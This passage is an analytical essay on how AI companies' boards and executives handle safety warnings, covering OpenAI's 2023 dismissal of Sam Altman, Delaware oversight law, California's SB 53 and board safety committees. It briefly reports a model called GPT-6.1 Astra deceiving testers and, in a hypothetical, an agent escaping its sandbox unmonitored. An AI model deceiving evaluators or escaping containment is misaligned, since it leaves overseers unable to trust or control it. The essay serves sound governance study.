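| Flawed training at Anthropic | Staff who ran and checked the training | No | A month without changes to the main training environments | – | Changes frozen |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception | Researchers testing the model | No, but earlier incidents were | A cancelled launch | An internal standard | Release shelved |

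Publicity helps explain OpenAI's decisions, since its costliest ones all came after the Hugging Face attack, but it can't explain Anthropic's decisions in February and April. OpenAI, too, says it halted internal access to a model designed for long tasks after failures in a limited staff trial, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

Leadership acted on some of the warnings that were most expensive to address, so the warnings it overruled were not simply the most expensive ones. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That is expensive, but probably far less expensive than halting training for two weeks. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In July, the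 executives changed their view of how likely a disaster was.

The type of evidence seems to matter more than the job of the person giving the warning. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra could show that it had scored worse than the previous model. The two employees who wrote about monitoring could show only that a check was missing, and a missing check produces no alarming results. Columbia's engineers had the same difficulty when they asked for images of the wing. Having the right job isn't enough without evidence of a bad result. OpenAI's expert testers warned about the sycophantic update in 2025, and leadership released it anyway.

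A written threshold can change who has to prove their case. Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that year that the company was moving towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. With Astra, OpenAI slowed down because it could not rule the danger out. The employees who worried about monitoring had no comparable rule to cite. Anthropic's freeze shows that leadership can act without a threshold, but employees can't rely on that.

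With so few cases, and several explanations often pointing the same way, these comparisons can't establish which factor was decisive.

### The case for overruling most warnings

Leaders receive many warnings, and most of them prove unfounded. An executive who stopped work for each one would never release anything, and less careful competitors would take the lead. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. He was describing the pressure on executives, but some of them might cite that pressure as a defence.

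An invented example shows when this defence holds. A company receives 100 serious warnings a year, of which five are right. Pausing a project costs $10 million, and ignoring a correct warning leads to $100 million of harm. Pausing for every warning would cost $1 billion, twice the $500 million cost of overruling them all. If ignoring a correct warning led to more than $200 million of harm, pausing every time would cost less, even though 95% of the warnings would still be wrong.

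But leaders can also investigate. If each investigation costs $200,000, finds four of the five real problems and wrongly confirms 10 of the false ones, the company spends $20 million on investigations and $140 million on 14 pauses. The problem it misses causes $100 million of harm, bringing the total to $260 million, about half the cost of overruling everyone. The defence therefore justifies refusing to pause for most warnings, but it doesn't justify refusing to investigate them.

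OpenAI's executives expected the sandbox to hold, which was a reason to keep testing on schedule. But they could have monitored a sample of the tests, or asked the security team how anyone would notice an escape. If they did neither, the number of mistaken warnings they usually receive does not excuse them. If someone looked into the emails and judged the risk to be small, the decision was more defensible, though still wrong.

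Repeated warnings also deserve more weight than single ones if the people giving them looked at the problem separately. Several employees who complain about the same shared repository may each have inspected it, or they may all have heard about it from one worried colleague. An executive can find out by asking each of them what they saw.

Overruled warnings that proved wrong rarely become news, because an employee whose fear did not come true has little reason to call a reporter, and few editors would print the story. If OpenAI's executives had overruled 50 warnings in the first half of 2026 and 49 had been mistaken, the public might know only about the one about monitoring. The reported cases show that leaders sometimes overrule people who are right, but not how often they do.

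The successes are also a biased sample, because companies choose which ones to announce. It is hard to tell whether a pause was necessary, since nobody sees what would have happened without it. Rejected warnings are easier to check afterwards. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated alerts about flawed environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing these alerts, but it has not said how many of the dismissals were correct.

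## What the OpenAI board was and was not told in 2023

Directors often depend on executives to tell them about warnings, including warnings those same executives have overruled. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted what he told it, but he was back within five days. The directors, the executives who gave them evidence and Altman have since given their accounts, several of them under oath. As a result, outsiders probably know more about what this board heard, and from whom, than they do about any other AI company's board.

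### The board and the five days in November

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled the company that built and sold its models. The directors' job was to pursue the nonprofit's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, not to earn money for investors. Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that this structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

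The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the decision to dismiss Altman on November 16, according to The Verge (2026). They announced it the next day, removed Brockman from the board, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. According to Good Morning America, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return. Microsoft, a major investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. On November 21, OpenAI agreed to take both men back. Of the four directors who had voted to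 dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Toner's account

Toner gave her fullest public explanation in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright, and she gave four examples.

Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said that nobody told the board in advance and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and developers had been able to use the model family behind it since March 2022. This is plausible for the first days, before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be. It would be less plausible if the board was discussing products of similar size at the time, but Toner did not say what was on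 its agenda.

She also said Altman repeatedly told the directors he had no financial interest in OpenAI but did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. Altman has often said he holds no direct stake in OpenAI. At the 2026 trial he confirmed that he has an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

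In her third example, which bears most directly on safety, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly know how well the processes worked or what to change. She did not say on the podcast which processes she meant.

The last example concerned Toner herself. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

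Toner acknowledged that each incident could be read innocently. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that this was why the directors took so long to act. She has an interest in defending a decision that cost her a board seat, and she was not cross-examined in the interview, but she knew first-hand what the board heard.

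### What the witnesses said under oath

Much of the sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission for profit. His lawyers spent a lot of time on Altman's 2023 dismissal because they wanted to show that Altman was dishonest. In May 2026 the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned OpenAI's change into a commercial business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman had misled the board.

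Toner repeated the core of her account in recorded testimony. She said the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told it. She also blamed repeated crises on his behaviour.

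A third former director, Shivon Zilis, supported the complaint about ChatGPT, saying the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released it without telling the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Toner, who had no comparable tie to Musk, agrees with her on this point.

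Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and after the dismissal she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company would fall apart.

Sutskever gave the most detailed evidence, first in a deposition in October 2025 and then in court. A partial copy of the deposition is online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In a 52-page memo for the independent directors, he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

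Sutskever had seen some of this conduct himself. He said, for example, that Altman had told him and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But he knew much of the rest only from Murati, who had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. His source was Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

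An oath makes lying riskier, but sworn testimony can still be second-hand. The strongest parts of this evidence are what Toner, McCauley and Zilis say the board was told, and what Murati says Altman told her. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to criticise it. But Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI and believes it is probably paying his legal fees for the case.

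### Safety reviews before releases

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which was not part of the board of directors, reviewed new models before release. Toner testified that the group's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board, and that this was false. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in question, found that his account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the review anyway.

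Sutskever gave this episode its own section in the memo. He had believed Murati, and under questioning he said that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He also said he had realised only in hindsight that he did not know whether Altman had wanted it reviewed.

Murati may have been right, since she was describing her own conversations. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as that Kwon said something ambiguous and Altman heard what he wanted to hear. Either way, her testimony is about what Altman told another executive. It doesn't show that he gave the directors false information about this model, which would be closer to Toner's complaint.

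Musk's side was paying David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked him to assume a harsher version of events, in which Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer fits David Marx's principle of judging the choice and not its result. But if Murati did send the model through safety review, part of the lawyer's assumption was wrong.

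Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described another case, in which Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to establish reliable habits before its technology became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may be true, but OpenAI's directors can't learn from that comparison whether their own company completed its reviews.

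### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies that he was dishonest, and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say so. According to Quartz (2026), he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming.

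Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied to Toner's podcast in a statement. South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that the company was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He mainly argued that an outside investigation had already dealt with them.

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the directors' decision to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, and concluded that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances, or what the company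 had told investors and customers.

WilmerHale faulted the board for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving him a chance to answer its concerns. The firm found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that it also accepted that the directors had acted in good faith and had not expected to destabilise the company (OODA Loop, 2024).

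WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement of November 17 had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, chiefly that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The published summary does not reveal whether the lawyers thought the directors were right about his candour, so it supports Altman less than a quick reading suggests. OpenAI has not published a full report, and the New Yorker reported in 2026 that WilmerHale had never written one.

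WilmerHale's conclusion about safety can also be reconciled with Toner's account. Toner rejects the theory that a frightening technical advance had alarmed the directors. She complained that she could not rely on what Altman said about safety processes, and WilmerHale may have counted that as part of the breakdown in trust. If the firm meant that inaccurate information about safety played no part at all, its conclusion contradicts her account, and outsiders can't tell which is correct without the underlying interviews.

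### Whether the board depended on the man it was overseeing

The directors' defence rests on an argument that applies to other companies too:

1. A board cannot oversee what it does not know about.
2. OpenAI's board received its information through the chief executive.
3. So the board's oversight of the chief executive depended on the chief executive.

Directors who have not heard of a release cannot delay it or ask about its risks, but they can still judge the person who reports to them. OpenAI's directors could conclude that Altman's word was unreliable by comparing what he told them with what they learned elsewhere, without establishing whether any model was dangerous. General distrust, however, gives a board little idea which launch to delay or which test to question, so replacing the chief executive was one of the few steps that fitted what the directors knew.

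If Zilis is right that the directors protested about ChatGPT, they knew for a year before Altman's dismissal that executives could launch a product without telling them. They had the authority to require written notice before every release and regular reports from the Deployment Safety Board, and could have done so without proving that Altman was dishonest.

Only some of the board's information came through the chief executive. The routine reports did, and McCauley's testimony suggests that the directors relied on these heavily. But two directors besides Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company and saw its operations for themselves. Staff could also write to the directors, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did when he sent them his security memo. According to OpenAI, management also told the board about the security breach that preceded that memo.

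Yet Sutskever's presence on the board helped less than one might expect. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He testified that he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left for unrelated reasons, and he thought removing Altman had become feasible. An insider who expects the board to side with the chief executive has good reason to say nothing, or to speak only to directors he trusts. The directors' independence from Altman therefore affected how much they heard, as well as what they did about it.

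The directors could also have tested what executives told them without relying on anyone to speak up. Suppose executives report over two years that 20 releases passed a safety review, but three did not. A director who asks to see the review papers for five of the 20, chosen at random, has about a 60% chance of picking at least one of the three. Knowing that any statement might be checked should also make the executives more careful. Management would probably supply the papers, which weakens this check and is one reason Jonas Schuett wants AI developers to have internal auditors who report to the board.

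### What happened when the directors went to other sources

The directors eventually used other sources. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. As far as Sutskever could remember, D'Angelo then asked him whether he had screenshots. Murati provided them, and Sutskever assembled the memo. Toner said the two executives' reports had materially added to the board's own worries.

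Serious allegations about a chief executive reached the independent directors without passing through him, and in that sense the route worked. The difficulty was that everyone involved thought it had to stay secret. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He sent it to the directors by a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

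Secrecy made the allegations hard to check. In his memo, Sutskever named people who could have confirmed or corrected the allegations, and suggested that the directors speak to two of them, the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so. He had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review, or to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said that it hadn't occurred to him. He did not remember the directors discussing whether to approach any of the people he had named. The independent directors may have made inquiries without telling him, but probably not extensive ones, since WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry.

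Sutskever testified that second-hand knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". Asking Kwon might have shown whether the claim about the legal department was accurate. But Kwon worked for Altman, and the directors would have had to trust him not to tell Altman they had asked. They could have reduced that risk by requesting the safety board's records on every recent model as part of an ordinary review.

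The same secrecy made the decision hard to defend once it became public. Employees had not seen the memo and heard only that Altman had not been candid. According to McCauley, the directors learned that Altman and Brockman were calling staff and describing an "evil coup". That report is second-hand, but the two men very likely did put their side to colleagues. Even Murati, whose screenshots had filled the memo, asked the directors for a better explanation. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

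The board's oversight depended partly on Altman. The directors could dismiss him without his help, and they did. But he had been the main source of information for employees as well as for the board, and employees had much more reason to believe him than to believe directors whom few of them knew. A board's power to appoint and dismiss a chief executive is much weaker if most of the staff will leave when the board uses it.

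The directors' inexperience may explain the outcome almost as well as withheld information does. Sutskever, himself a director, said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced in board matters". He recalled that Toner and McCauley attended some board meetings in person but probably not all. A more experienced board might have demanded regular safety reports years earlier, hired its own lawyers to investigate before acting, and prepared a public explanation. This doesn't refute the complaint about withheld information, because wrong answers would leave an experienced board badly informed too. But an experienced board would have been more likely to notice in time and to have options short of dismissal.

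The deposition also complicates Toner's fourth example. Sutskever thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for her, as an OpenAI director, to publish the paper praising Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least at one point he supported her leaving. Altman may still have misrepresented other directors' views, as Toner alleges. But Sutskever, who was also a director, had his own objections to her paper, so the pressure on her did not come only from false statements.

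### Safety findings and candour in general

No public evidence shows that Altman withheld from the directors a test result showing that a model was dangerous. Most of the allegations concern other matters, such as a product launch, the ownership of a fund and the treatment of executives. The safety allegations are about whether the company carried out its reviews and described them accurately.

These allegations are still relevant to safety findings, because a skipped review produces no alarming result to escalate. The same is true of the missing monitoring that two OpenAI employees complained about. A board that wrongly believes the review took place will be reassured by the absence of bad news. Directors therefore need to know which tests the company ran as well as the results.

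Boards also find it harder to discover that they have been misinformed about safety than about most other things. OpenAI's directors found out about ChatGPT as soon as it launched, because the public did too, and the ownership of a fund usually appears in official documents. But when a company skips a safety review and the model causes no visible harm, customers and journalists have no reason to notice. The directors will learn of it only from someone inside, or by checking the records themselves. By Murati's account, for example, the review went ahead only because she asked Kwon whether Altman's statement was true.

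A chief executive whom directors catch being evasive about a product launch may still be reliable about safety. Someone may tell colleagues what they want to hear about their jobs and still report test results scrupulously, especially if he takes the dangers of AI seriously. But the directors can't confirm this without a second source, and an error about safety could do far more harm. It would therefore be reasonable for them to seek independent information about safety even when the evidence against the chief executive is too weak to justify dismissing him.

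In 2023, OpenAI's board could have had the Deployment Safety Board send its decisions directly to the independent directors, with a list of every model that had not gone through review. Altman could have stayed in his job, and the directors would not have had to decide whether he was a liar. The new board created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and that September OpenAI gave a committee of directors the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Fortune (2024) reported.

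## Laws and offices meant to keep a board informed

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could have demanded regular safety reports, but they seem not to have done so. Company law gives directors a reason to demand such reports, and newer AI laws require companies to tell directors some things whether or not they ask. A company can also create offices, such as a board committee or an internal audit team, to gather information for the directors.

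These arrangements matter most when the chief executive would rather not tell the board. Suppose a chief executive learns that an agent has escaped its sandbox twice and that nobody was monitoring it. The company is a few weeks from raising money, and some directors would want to delay the next model if they knew. He tells the few people who know about the escapes that he will deal with the problem, and he leaves it out of his report to the board.

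### The oversight duty

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe the companies. One of these is a duty of oversight, which comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after illegally rewarding doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them.

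In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court described two ways to breach this duty. Directors may fail to set up any reporting system, or they may set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring serious warnings. In both cases a shareholder must prove that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. The suit concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions. The suit failed because the bank had a programme for detecting such transactions and the board received regular reports on it. The programme's poor performance was not evidence of bad faith.

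Shareholders did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 some of it was contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. A shareholder's lawyers obtained the board's minutes and found no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but the minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them.

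Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations at every meeting. The Supreme Court said that food safety was "mission critical" for such a company, and that briefings left to the managers' discretion were not a board-level system. The court decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach, and it let the suit proceed. The defendants later settled for $60 million.

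Boeing's shareholders made a similar case after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to their complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the directors. Executives chose when to tell the directors about safety, and their reports were mostly favourable. The board's first call about the October crash took place more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

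In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed Boeing's shareholders to argue that the board had no system and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with relevant safety or engineering experience and to appoint an ombudsperson whom some employees could go to with concerns.

Executives have an oversight duty too. In a 2023 case, shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The judge, Travis Laster, reasoned that directors depend on executives for information, so executives must make a good-faith effort to gather it and pass serious warnings upward. Executives are normally responsible only for their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, but a grave enough warning may oblige them to report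 a problem outside it. Laster initially let the claim against Fairhurst proceed, but the suit ended weeks later after he found that the directors had responded to the problem.

The imagined chief executive would therefore breach his duty by deliberately hiding the escapes, and a head of security who knowingly helped him might also breach hers or his. The directors probably would not breach theirs if they had a real reporting system and he evaded it. But only the company, or shareholders acting for it, can enforce the duty, and neither would know about the escapes. The duty is more useful before any concealment because, since *Marchand*, directors who let a chief executive decide what they hear about the company's gravest danger risk a court concluding that they had no reporting system.

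### Why most claims fail

A company's board normally decides whether to sue over harm to the company. Shareholders who want to sue without the board's consent must usually give specific reasons to think that at least half the directors could not judge the matter fairly, for instance because they face a substantial risk of liability themselves. For a board of ten, shareholders need to gather evidence about what five directors knew without yet being able to question any of them under oath.

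Most of this evidence comes from the company's own records. Shareholders with a proper purpose may inspect them, but in March 2025 Delaware's legislature limited this right mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. The imagined chief executive put nothing in those papers. A gap in the minutes helped Blue Bell's shareholders, but only because it was so complete that the directors seemed never to have asked.

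Courts have also hesitated to hold directors responsible for dangers that don't involve their company breaking the law. In 2020 hackers used software from SolarWinds to reach its customers, including government agencies. The board committee in charge of cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on the subject for 26 months. A judge dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that SolarWinds broke any law and partly because a poor reporting system is not the same as bad faith.

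### How the duty applies to an AI developer

Like Blue Bell, Anthropic and OpenAI each depend on one kind of product, so a court would probably regard the safety of their models as mission critical. The comparison is weaker for Google's parent company, which sells many other things. Until recently, a shareholder suit would also have met the objection that ended the SolarWinds case, because few laws dealt with dangerous models. A large developer that violates its published safety framework now breaks California law, so a board that never checks whether the company follows its framework is more exposed to such a suit than it was in 2024.

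OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety committee, so it would be hard to argue that the company has no reporting system. A claim would have to concern warnings that directors or executives ignored. The employees who complained about unmonitored tests had emailed top executives, but nobody has shown publicly whether the emails reached a director. Frenkel and colleagues report that, according to employees, Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was not closely involved. An executive who honestly but wrongly judged the risk to be small would not have breached the duty, but one who recognised a serious danger and kept it from the board might have.

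The duty also protects the company rather than the public. If a model hurt people outside the company but cost its developer little, shareholders would have little to recover. Private companies have fewer shareholders who might sue, and most are investors or employees, who may not want a lawsuit just before a sale of shares.

### California's SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended "trust but verify" and named whistleblower protections and outside evaluation among the main tools. It took no position on particular bills. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill, which took effect in January 2026.

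The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including their assessments of catastrophic risk;
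- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

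None of these four duties requires the company to tell its directors anything, so state officials could receive a summary of the risks from internal models without the board ever seeing it. The directors could fix this by asking for a copy.

The rule that does concern the board is about employees' reports. A large developer must provide an anonymous way for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents to report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

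This is a serious obstacle for the imagined chief executive. If one member of the security team reports the escapes, the company must show the report to the directors within about three months, even if he thinks the matter closed. To stop it, he would have to persuade whoever runs the channel to break the law. But somebody has to report first, and an engineer who discovered the escapes while repairing the network might not be a covered employee. The law also doesn't extend this channel to contractors. The reporter might need to point to a breach, because two escapes that harmed nobody may not look like a catastrophic risk.

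What counts as a breach depends on which document the company has chosen to be bound by. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, says that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging danger thresholds and safeguards. If so, an employee who finds that executives bypassed the advisory group could report a breach of company policy, but not necessarily of the law.

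The penalties are also weakest for failing to keep the board informed. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a developer breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or makes certain false statements, but not when it fails to share employees' reports with directors. The duty to share those reports is part of the labour code, under which employees can sue over retaliation, but a director who never received a report has no obvious remedy.

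### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's code of practice gives developers one way to meet their duty under the AI Act to manage systemic risks. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to make a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing those risks. They also agree to put someone, such as a head of internal audit, in charge of assuring that body that the company's safety processes are adequate. The code lets companies decide when to make such reports.

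Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. The AI Act itself is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. The imagined chief executive could sign the code and still appoint a timid head of audit, but he would have committed in writing to having someone else tell the board whether the company's controls work.

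New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, but it does not require SB 53's anonymous channel or quarterly reports to directors. The short deadline might still help a board indirectly, because staff must involve lawyers and engineers to prepare a report in that time, and it is harder to keep a secret among that many people.

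Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law's framework rules, according to a provision quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The provisions quoted in the paper don't name the board as a recipient of the audit. If management hires the auditor and reads the report first, the directors may receive only a summary. The audit also checks only compliance with the law, so an auditor could properly approve a company whose sandbox had leaked, if the company had reported the leak or wasn't required to.

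In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it also covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

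The table shows what each rule means for directors. A dash means that the rule sets no interval or has no provision that an interval would apply to.

| Rule | What must reach the board | How often | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Anonymous reports from covered employees, and the company's responses | At least quarterly | Yes, but the $1 million penalty does not cover this duty |
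| Code of practice (EU) | Assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate | – | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act behind it binds |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Nothing specific | – | Yes, from January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Not specified; an outsider audits compliance | Audit every year | Yes |
| White House accord | Oversight by a board committee | – | No |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

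In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a committee to advise it on safety, with Altman, the chief executive, as one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

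The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Directors of the commercial company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The safety and security committee, now part of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards, up to halting a release.

It has used its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain. Its requests for more data had delayed other releases, and he said executives had not resisted. He gave no details that would show how serious the problems were.

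Management had brought those models to the committee before release. The imagined agent escaped during testing, when there was no release to approve, and the Hugging Face attack also began in a test. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the committee was overseeing its review of that attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier sandbox failures, which is the more important question for a board trying to prevent another attack.

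The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. However, the restructuring terms require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and people it reasonably needs. The group also objected that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter sat on the company's board too. Those directors have to check decisions for the nonprofit that they helped make for the company.

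The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear how it makes decisions. A specialist is more likely to notice that a report on a month of hacking tests mentions no incidents, and to ask who was monitoring the tests.

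An executive can keep a committee ignorant by saying nothing if the committee relies on executives to report problems. OpenAI could require its security team to send every alert of the highest severity to the committee and management at the same time. To keep an alert from the committee, the chief executive would then have to stop a message that staff were required to send, and several people would know he had done it.

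### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive cannot easily hide a danger from the board by himself, because he and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the duty of sending it risk assessments. The officer could defeat the plan by insisting that the assessments include the two escapes. If the officer agreed to leave them out, the directors would depend on internal feedback or an employee's noncompliance report to learn of them.

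The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less reason than investors to want a problem kept quiet before a share sale. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, they gain the power to elect directors in stages, until they can choose a majority of the board. If they learned of the deception, they could eventually replace directors who tolerated it. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, although doing so to protect a chief executive who had hidden a danger would be hard to defend in public.

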